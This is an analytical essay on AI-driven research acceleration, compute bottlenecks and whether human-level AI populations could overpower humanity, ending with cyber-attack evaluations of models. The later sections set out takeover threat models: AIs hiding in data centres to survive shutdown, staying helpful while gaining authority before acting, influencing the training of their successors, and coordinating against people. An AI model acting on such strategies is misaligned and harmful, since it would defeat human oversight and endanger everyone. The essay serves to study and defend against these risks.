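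| Quality of researchers | Nobody above today's median | Normal mix | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three of that speed.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If losing that much labour slows research about tenfold, a similar or larger increase in labour should speed it up by at least as much. Greenblatt's best guess is a 20-fold speedup for AutomatedCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why the speed and number of human researchers happen to be at the point where further increases would hardly help.

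The guess already includes steeply diminishing returns. AutomatedCorp has ten million researcher-years of labour and NormalCorp has 4,000, so AutomatedCorp would make only 20 times the progress with 2,500 times the labour and better researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland count the 50-fold increase in staff as worth only about a factor of three, because so many researchers would duplicate each other's work.

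One objection is that SlowCorp's experiments might fail because of networking rather than its staff. If NormalCorp runs ten million chips for a year, SlowCorp has to run about 500 million at once to use the same computing power in a week, and that many chips might not be able to exchange data quickly enough. AutomatedCorp has an advantage here because it could spread one training run over five of its 50 years. The real company it represents would have to finish the same run in about five weeks, using 50 times as many chips.

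Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore these effects, which makes the comparison of labour fairer. In practice, though, some experiments can't be spread over more chips without losing efficiency, and others depend on the results of earlier ones. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would spend much of its extra time waiting for experiments to finish.

Another objection is that companies have adapted to their present mix of staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but would hardly benefit from 100 times as much. Research might likewise slow down a lot with less labour but speed up only a little with more.

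Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012, so research evidently doesn't require one narrow ratio of inputs. They add that companies can't buy staff who think 50 times as fast, so companies didn't choose today's speed of thought. The second point is strong, but the first is weaker because researchers had years to adapt their methods as computing power grew. The growth since 2012 therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company suddenly had 2,500 times the labour and no additional chips.

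### When computing power is the bottleneck

Economists express this disagreement with a formula. Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and K the computing power available for experiments. If both have equal weight, research output is:

R = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, neither can replace the other, and the scarcer one determines the output. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L). Suppose both inputs start at 1 and computing power stays there while labour grows.

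| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1/(½ + ½/L). More labour shrinks only the second term, so output never reaches 2. The equal weights are only an illustration, and if computing power had a weight of a quarter, the limit would be 4. Greenblatt's factor of 20 would require an elasticity of about 0.9 with equal weights, ignoring differences in quality and duplicated work.

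The elasticity depends on what researchers can do with extra thinking. They could find mistakes before starting an expensive run, test an idea on a small model first, or get more information from results they already have. These all replace computing power with labour. But if an idea works only in very large models, researchers eventually have to train one to find out.

### Estimates of the elasticity

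Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek), using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

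In the first version of the estimate, a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, which grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

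The same data therefore imply that 100 times the labour would either multiply output by 35 or leave it unchanged, depending on which version is used. Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of the largest models changed the first estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. The second version probably goes too far the other way, since companies do learn from smaller experiments.

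Poor data make both estimates less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research used a third as much computing power as training at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for that year, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The elasticity wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but it could change a lot if the true ratio shifted over the decade.

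If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that better software can cause an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. But in that case, human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, computing power doesn't set a limit, and the outcome depends on whether the extra labour outpaces the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

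Later work hasn't settled the number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary how much labour and computing power its teams get, then compare their progress. This experiment would be expensive, but AI labour might make it cheaper.

### More copies or more capable copies

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on research tasks it can already perform, so increasing it is like adding more copies. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. An economic model that instead treats all research labour as one quantity implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research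 than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Suppose AI can perform 90% of research tasks, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Even with unlimited copies of the AI, moving every human researcher to the remaining 10% would make research only ten times as fast, much as in Amdahl's law. If tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.61, the limit rises to about 370 times. That elasticity comes from an existing Epoch AI model of automation and isn't a new measurement. Tadepalli considers elasticities from 0 to 0.83.

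A lasting acceleration requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips must handle more work, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the threshold of 2. Progress in capability is further above its own threshold. Both exceeded their thresholds in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

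These results suggest that a shortage of AI labour could hold research back even after AI can do most of the tasks. But Tadepalli's definition of efficiency includes doing the same task better at the same cost, so some of what looks like extra copies is greater skill. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held.

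Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, that increase would raise productivity by about 1%, enough to make algorithms another 1% more efficient, and the process would sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point, so a 1% efficiency gain leads to only about 0.6% more, and the gains shrink with each round. But they also see evidence that the effect per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

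The gains might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. AI can at most double the software's efficiency, so very fast progress on that problem would soon stop. AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at work whose results are harder to check.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between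 March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

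METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the extra progress, then without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled how much AI contributed.

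Other measures of AI's help give larger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a survey in an Anthropic document in which respondents estimated a roughly fourfold gain in their own productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that research may not speed up as much as code output. When code is easier to produce, engineers may try ideas they would previously have judged not worth the effort, and most of those ideas may fail. Code can also sit unused while researchers wait for chips.

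Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away.

That is possible, but a doubling doesn't show how much further research could speed up. With equal weights and fixed computing power, an elasticity of 1 means that four times the labour produces a doubling, and adding more labour can produce much larger gains. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour produces nearly a doubling, and adding more gains almost nothing. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how much AI labour and computing power Anthropic had added.

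Even if the pace of AI progress doubled and then stopped accelerating, AI would be harder to control. If a year's worth of progress now takes six months, a team that needs four months to understand a new model has two months left, instead of eight, before an equally large advance.

Anthropic has its own early warning threshold for risks from automated research and development. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

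### Better judgement about experiments

If computing power limits research, choosing better experiments can help more than adding researchers. Suppose an AI chose its experiments so well that it learned twice as much from the same computing power. In the formula for research output, this is equivalent to doubling the number of chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the labour raises output from 1 to 1.98. Adding the better choices nearly doubles output again, to 3.9, while adding another million copies of the AI instead would add almost nothing, because the company already has all the labour it can use.

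Such a gain could come partly from speed rather than skill. A model might choose better experiments because it has time to compare hundreds of plans before running one. Testing the same weights with different amounts of reasoning would reveal this effect. But extra time helps only if the model can recognize the best plan, which takes skill.

The evidence on how well models judge research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas for AI research compared well with human ones. They also cite 2026 work by Trehan and Chopra, who found weaknesses in models' research taste and in how the models carried out ideas.

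There may also be a limit to what better choices can achieve. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, the chance of picking a good one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten would work. A researcher with a β of 0.9 picks a good idea 91% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the better researcher progresses 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

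The size of this limit depends on the assumption that the weaker researcher recognizes the best idea a tenth of the time. On a problem where human researchers have almost no idea what will work, β could be close to zero and the advantage could be far greater. Luuk also assumes that every test takes a fixed time, but a more skilled researcher might invent a quicker one.

Research speed is still limited by how long each test takes. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times as fast. Many software experiments take minutes, so an AI with good judgement could make very rapid progress on them. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and until training ends, even many copies of an AI with excellent judgement can only predict the finished model's performance from smaller models.

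## Whether AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity

If AI research stalled once AIs were about as skilled as capable people, companies could still run more copies, speed them up and connect them to more of the world. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs like these could defeat all of humanity if they tried, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

### Karnofsky's argument

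Karnofsky's Cold Takes post doesn't number its premises, but the argument needs six:

1. Each AI can do roughly any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. The AIs are very numerous, with a population comparable to humanity's.
3. They share the aim of overthrowing people and co-operate to achieve it.
4. They can get enough money, equipment and access to act on that aim.
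5. Enough of them survive people's attempts to switch them off.
6. Human defenders, and any AIs on their side, fail to stop the rest.

Premise 1 sets the AIs' skill at the human level. Copying is almost enough to establish premise 2. Tools and access establish part of premise 4, and having copies in many places helps with premise 5. Speed and memory help with premises 4 to 6, because AIs that plan and react quickly are harder to stop. But no amplifier establishes premise 3, that the AIs join forces against humanity, because copying an honest AI only produces more honest AIs. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep designing AIs that do this, and leaves the reasons to later posts. His argument therefore covers what AIs could do and includes no estimate of how likely they are to do it.

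Karnofsky thinks this is enough to justify worry, because hardly anything on Earth could end civilization even if it tried. He compares the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make similar use of what Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI: the science stalls, people ban the research, the AIs' goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They argue that a stall short of superintelligence wouldn't be enough if millions of human-level AIs controlled large parts of the economy and many weapons. That is probably right, but the example assumes the AIs already have the resources in premise 4.

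Getting those resources is harder than Karnofsky's account suggests. He expects the AIs to earn as much as highly paid scientists, engineers and traders, use the money to rent more chips, and build an economy at least as big as the human one. But high pay depends partly on scarcity. If 300 million AI programmers joined the tens of millions of human ones, the price of programming would collapse, and customers would get much of the benefit. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) adds that the proceeds may go to the AIs' owners. An AI that earns a company a million dollars can't spend the money unless it steals it or someone lets it control the account.

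### Ricón's version

José Luis Ricón, who writes the Nintil blog, reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a different argument. He assumed that AI can't improve itself without limit, can't invent exotic technology such as self-copying nanomachines, and can't manipulate people better than the best human con artist. He then imagined a company like Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember everything they want to, and think 100 times as fast as normal. He thinks this company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

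The imaginary company is close to a test with skill held fixed, since its employees are otherwise ordinary people. Its 180,000 employees would do 18 million person-years of thinking every year, with no time lost to meetings. The AI in Ricón's full scenario is a weaker test because it also understands the world much more accurately than people do.

Ricón also points out that the danger depends on the AI's surroundings. The same AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle and very little in 17th-century London. Today it could rent computers, impersonate people on video and hire people remotely.

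Ricón agrees with the core of Karnofsky's argument but thinks Karnofsky counted too many copies by considering only arithmetic operations and ignoring the memory needed to hold each model. Ricón calculated that if OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1,024 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, those chips could do enough arithmetic to run about 125,000 copies. But the model takes up 350 gigabytes, so the chips could hold only about 90 sets of its weights. The objection is sound but overstated, because one loaded set of weights can serve many conversations at once. Estimates based on tokens avoid the problem, and they put OpenAI's capacity in 2025 at millions of worker-equivalents.

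Ricón thinks the argument doesn't need a large population, because one fast system with a good memory and good plans would be dangerous enough. For work that divides easily, a thousand ordinary copies can achieve the same thing as one copy running a thousand times as fast. The difference matters more for defence. A single system is easier to remove than a large population because it is only one target. But it also satisfies premise 3 more easily, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to co-operate, whereas the members of a population may disagree or expose each other.

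### Intelligence and power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people often confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Technology and institutions have made people vastly more powerful than they were thousands of years ago, although their brains have hardly changed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want safety work to focus on keeping capable AI from gaining power, for example by limiting its permissions and monitoring it.

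Grace similarly compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Even great scientists add only a little to what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

This argument works well against fearing one AI that is slightly smarter than a person, but it is less reassuring about a population of AIs as large as a society. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, ten million worker-equivalents could do that much thinking in 11 days, though they would still have to wait years for factories to be built. Grace accepts that AIs are probably better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But a person's power also depends on having a job, property, legal rights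 and people who listen to them, and humans may not give AIs these.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. But this keeps people safe only if they withhold power from AIs, and AI companies' customers have strong reasons to hand over more of it every year.

### Whether people with AI tools can keep up

People can use AI tools to compete with AIs. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, then both computer scientists at Harvard, argued in 2022 that AI will excel at short tasks with quick feedback, and that people can use it for those tasks while keeping long-term strategy for themselves. In their view, an AI with long-term plans of its own would then have no decisive advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead, however clever they are.

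Weather forecasting shows why extra thinking may help little. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times as precisely delays a given error by only ten doublings, or about 20 days. Politics and war may be similarly hard to predict. Leaders also don't seem to need exceptional intelligence. In a 2018 study of Swedish men by Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, the median head of a large company was only in about the top 17% for cognitive ability.

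Barak and Edelman make a good case against a superhuman planner that foresees everything. Their argument is weaker against a fast AI, which doesn't need to see far ahead if it can keep changing its plan before people respond. Chess is a discouraging example. People once added a lot to a computer's play, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person would add almost nothing in most games.

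Grace expects the gap between an independent AI and a person with equivalent tools to be largest in brief, fast tasks. Someone making one big financial decision loses little by stopping to use a calculator, but someone who needs an answer every second doesn't have time to. People with AI tools could probably keep up when planning a budget or designing a vaccine trial, but would fall behind when defending a network by hand.

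The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that human brains can think anything an AI can, and that technology can even out the differences in speed and memory. Ricón replies that those differences are very hard to even out. Someone who did ten calculations a second would need more than a century to do the calculations a large language model does in milliseconds.

### Switching off the servers

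The most obvious defence is to switch the AIs off, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, computers that people can't find or are unwilling to switch off. Human allies might own it for them. Or the AIs might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

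Surviving copies matter only if they have somewhere to run. Ricón thinks the leading models will be too large for home computers, so securing the biggest data centres would protect most of the computing power that matters. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, replied that AIs might take over part of a data centre without its owner noticing. Spreading a model across distant sites may also be less of a handicap than Ricón assumed. In one simulation, training across eight cities on three continents was only 3.5 times slower.

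Running fewer AIs wouldn't completely solve the problem. Karnofsky borrows Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for a spark to describe a world with plenty of computing power and few AIs, where the first AI to escape could multiply quickly and face few AI defenders. That would be a serious danger if many suitable chips stood idle, but most are in use today, so their owners would probably notice if an AI took them over.

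Switching off a computer may also fail to stop what it started. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the whole process, which may continue through other software and through people who have already acted on the AI's output. Dependence on an AI can also make it hard to switch off. A hospital that relies on AI to schedule every operation can legally switch it off, but doctors would need another schedule by the next morning. Keeping a tested backup and staff who know how to use it makes switching off the AI much more practical.

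METR concluded in a May 2026 report that AI agents at the time did not yet pose this kind of threat. Agents have improved since, so the precautions are worth testing before anyone needs them.

### Rival AIs and the balance of power

Many companies and governments have AI, so rival systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky thought in 2022 that this would not help if AIs in general had different goals from people and were willing to work together. On this view, the relevant comparison is between the total resources of AIs and those of humans.

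By July 2025 Karnofsky was giving more weight to divisions among AIs. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be problems of co-ordination, especially between AIs at different companies. He expects well-behaved AIs and people to win if they have most of the resources, much as police usually prevail over criminals despite having to follow stricter rules. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial stake in the company.

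A model of battle that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 shows how much numbers could matter. If every fighter can attack any opponent:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each fighter × (number of fighters)²

If all fighters are equally effective, a side with 70% of them is (70/30)², or about 5.4, times as strong as the other side. Each fighter on the smaller side would have to be more than five times as effective to compensate. Real battles often don't fit the model, but it shows why the number of AIs that turn against people matters so much. If hostile AIs went from 30% to 70% of the total, the advantage would shift to them.

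A change that large could happen quickly, because copies of one model may all turn hostile for the same reason. If the world's AIs were split equally among four models, a flaw in one would affect 25% of them and a flaw in two would affect 50%. A large majority on humanity's side also offers less protection when one successful attack, such as releasing a dangerous virus, can do enormous harm.

### Warning signs

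Warning signs might let people stop an AI takeover. Karnofsky expects some, but he compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong, staying helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. Anyone worried about it would then have little evidence.

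Waiting is risky for the AI, though, because companies often replace their models within months, and the next model may not share the old one's aims. Karnofsky agrees that this could force an AI to act early, perhaps by trying to influence how the company trains its successors. He therefore thinks people should guard the training process above all.

Running many copies also gives people more warnings. If a million copies each had a 0.001% chance of acting too soon in any month, people would see about ten incidents a month. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents don't always wait until they are sure to win.

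People also have to recognize warning signs. Many businesses use AI under contracts that require the developer to delete all records of their conversations. Karnofsky worries that without these records, nobody could tell after a serious incident whether the AI or its user was responsible. He suggests keeping the records securely for a limited time, or offering customers benefits for sharing them. This precaution seems to take little money or effort compared with most of the alternatives.

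Even very good oversight may eventually fail. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over thousands of years and argue that increasingly powerful AIs require increasingly reliable safeguards. Oversight with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 years. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but people may make the safeguards more reliable as they gain experience. People would have a good chance of making these improvements if the AIs' skill really stopped at the human level.

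### Dependence on human industry

People still run the power stations and chip factories that AIs need. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Ricón quotes, argues that without human co-operation even a very intelligent AI would be an "impotent brain in a vat".

If 10% of an AI population's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be gone in seven years. The AIs therefore couldn't kill everyone immediately and carry on alone unless they could build an industry to make replacements in time. Ricón concludes that without exotic technology, AIs would need either human help or a large number of general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone could develop good robots without a lot of trial and error.

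But Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement, and rulers have often forced people to work for them. AIs' dependence on human workers is therefore a weaker obstacle to people losing control, and it will weaken further as companies automate factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Companies and states

Large organizations already have many of the advantages that worry Karnofsky and Ricón. A big company can do far more than any one person, works on thousands of problems at once and pursues goals that don't always match the public's. Grace points out that much of the usual argument for existential risk from AI applies equally well to companies, which cause real problems but few people consider a threat to human existence. So either something missing from the argument makes companies less dangerous, or the argument overstates the danger of AI.

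Ricón replies that companies are slow because their employees sleep, hold meetings and think only at human speed. Employees also restrain companies. A company that planned to overthrow the government would need thousands of them to take part, and many would refuse or tell someone. Copies of an AI might not refuse or tell anyone. An organization of AIs could also keep operating without any of the people it was supposed to serve, whereas even the most ruthless company consists of humans who need food and air.

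History is also less reassuring than the comparison suggests, because millions of people have lost control to organizations run by other people. By the early 1800s, the British East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. The British government eventually took control of the territory, but India did not become independent until 1947. States have done much worse to the people they ruled.

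Companies and states are therefore good evidence that numbers and co-ordination don't quickly lead to human extinction. They are weak evidence that people would remain free under a more powerful organization, and we can learn little from them about one with no human members.

### What each route to catastrophe needs

Karnofsky now judges each route to overpowering humanity partly by what would happen if a huge number of new minds joined the effort. He argues that a million more scientists would speed up most sciences, but a million more persuasion experts would change few votes. Copies of an AI are therefore much more dangerous in some kinds of work than in others.

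The table applies this approach to AIs as skilled as competent professionals. "Needed" means the route is probably closed without the amplifier, and "faster" means the amplifier only makes the route quicker or cheaper. The entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Route | Speed | Copies | Tools and access | Memory | Remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Faster | Faster | Needed | Needed for a long campaign | Turning disruption into lasting control |
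| Engineered pandemic | Slightly faster | Slightly faster | Needed | Faster | Slow physical work and testing |
| Military force | Faster | Needed | Needed | Faster | Weapons, fuel, repairs and holding territory |
| Gradual handover | Faster | Needed | Needed, and granted by people | Needed for continuing jobs | People's willingness to give up control for good |

Access is the only amplifier that every route requires. None of them strictly requires speed, though speed may determine whether defenders can respond in time.

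Karnofsky considers cyberattacks overrated as a cause of catastrophe. Few past attacks on essential services did great damage, because staff usually restarted the equipment by hand within hours. Physical attacks have done much more harm. If cyberattacks became worse, people could disconnect more systems or return to slower, safer payment methods. This argument is sensible for attacks that only cause disruption, but less convincing for attacks that give an AI control of other AIs, which Karnofsky himself considers a more serious danger.

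He also thinks a pandemic would be one of the worst strategies for an AI that wants power, because it wouldn't put the AI in charge of anything and would make everyone angry and alert. Ricón likewise doubts that an AI would start with a plague while it still needed human workers. But neither argument applies to people who want to cause mass death, so a pandemic remains one of the main dangers of AI misuse.

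Amplifiers such as speed and copying are best suited to a gradual handover of power, because people supply most of what the AI needs. An AI that is cheap, fast and always available doesn't have to defeat anyone if its employers keep giving it more authority. This is also the slowest route, so people have years to change their minds, but by the time they do, they may have lost the staff and knowledge to run things without AI.

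Large numbers of human-level AIs could also make people safer. Karnofsky thinks companies could get a lot of useful work out of somewhat misaligned AIs, just as societies get useful work out of people with bad motives, since most people who would like to rule the world never try. Ten million worker-equivalents could do 2.5 million person-years of safety research in three months, which would help if people could tell the good results from the bad. Karnofsky thinks things will probably turn out well, although he thinks humanity is handling AI terribly.

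### Why amplifiers can multiply one another

The amplifiers are more powerful together than separately. For work that divides easily:

tasks completed per day = N × s × h × a

N is the number of copies, s is the number of tasks each can attempt in a day, h is the share of tasks a copy can finish correctly, and a is the share for which it has the access it needs. Copying raises N, speed raises s, and tools and permissions raise a. Memory raises h on long tasks, as would greater skill.

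Suppose 1,000 copies can each attempt ten tasks a day, can do half of them correctly, and have the access they need for a tenth of those. Together they complete 500 tasks a day. Doubling any one of these four factors raises the total to 1,000 tasks a day, and doubling all four raises it to 8,000. One amplifier can also lead to another. Money can buy chips to run more copies, and if copies share notes, a password that one finds can give access to all the others.

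If any factor is zero, so is the product. A million fast copies with excellent memories can't empty a bank account that none of them can reach. Defenders therefore need to remove only one factor, and access is usually the easiest. A shared aim works the same way. If no copies wanted to overthrow people, premise 3 would fail however many copies there were, but if 1% of ten million did, there would be 100,000 of them.

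A bottleneck can limit how much work copies of an AI complete without reducing it to zero. If a person has to approve every task and can approve only 200 a day, the copies complete 200 tasks a day whether they could have done 500 or 8,000.

The formula is only an illustration and shouldn't be applied to every kind of risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that multiplying factors treats each one as essential, an assumption that has to be justified separately for each route. An AI that can do lasting damage with a single action doesn't need to survive a shutdown. An AI with no tools can still influence the world if people follow its advice, so access is rarely zero. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim, so the AIs don't need one of their own.

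The same paper divides the chance of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

total chance = (chance of a global catastrophe × chance that humanity never recovers from it) + chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe

In an invented example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 4%, the chance of never recovering from one is 5%, and the chance of a gradual and permanent loss of control is 1%. The total existential risk is then 0.2% + 1%, or 1.2%. If faster AI doubled the chance of a global catastrophe, the total would rise only to 1.4%. If cheap and plentiful copies instead doubled the chance of a permanent loss of control, it would rise to 2.2%. With these figures, an amplifier that mainly makes AI more useful to employers would add more existential risk than one that mainly makes attacks faster, although the attacks could still kill a great many people.

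## How safety tests and rules count amplifiers

Testers checking whether a model could carry out a dangerous attack have to choose which tools, how much computing power and how many attempts to give it. The result applies only to that setup. A customer who later connects the same model to better tools, or pays for ten times as much reasoning, may have a much more dangerous system that nobody has tested.

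### What testers have to choose

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect scores, as the 30-point difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed. Tools matter too, since a model without network access will fail any test of network attacks, however skilled it is.

Testers also choose how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in three of ten attempts. Testers could report a 30% success rate, or an 83% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The first figure is suitable when one failure would lock the attacker out, and the second when the attacker can practise in private. Neither is precise, because with only ten attempts the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be from 7% to 65%.

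Finally, testers limit how long each attempt can run, usually in tokens, steps, hours or dollars. The UK government's AI Security Institute caps its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but it lets testers compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks can no longer measure them. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the cap. Testers can sensibly use a low budget to track a trend, but it is a poor way to find out how dangerous a model could be.

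### How cyber results rise with the token budget

The AI Security Institute has also measured the effect of a larger token budget. It built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and, by the institute's estimate, would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the usual cap.

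In March 2026 the institute's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a budget of ten million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. The weights were the same, so the six extra steps came from letting the model work for longer. With the budget fixed at ten million tokens, 18 months of progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 had raised the average from 1.7 steps to 9.8. Multiplying the budget by ten therefore raised the average about three quarters as much as 18 months of better models did.

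The table gives results for complete attacks with the 100-million-token budget. Cooling Tower is a second simulation, in which the target is industrial equipment.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 3 of 10 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

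Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and the institute expects they would have risen further with more. The scores therefore show what the models did within a token limit that the testers chose. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The simulations are easier than most real attacks because the agent starts inside the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. These differences particularly affect the budget result. An agent that needs 100 million tokens of trial and error might succeed in the simulation, but a real company's security staff could shut it out within the first hour.

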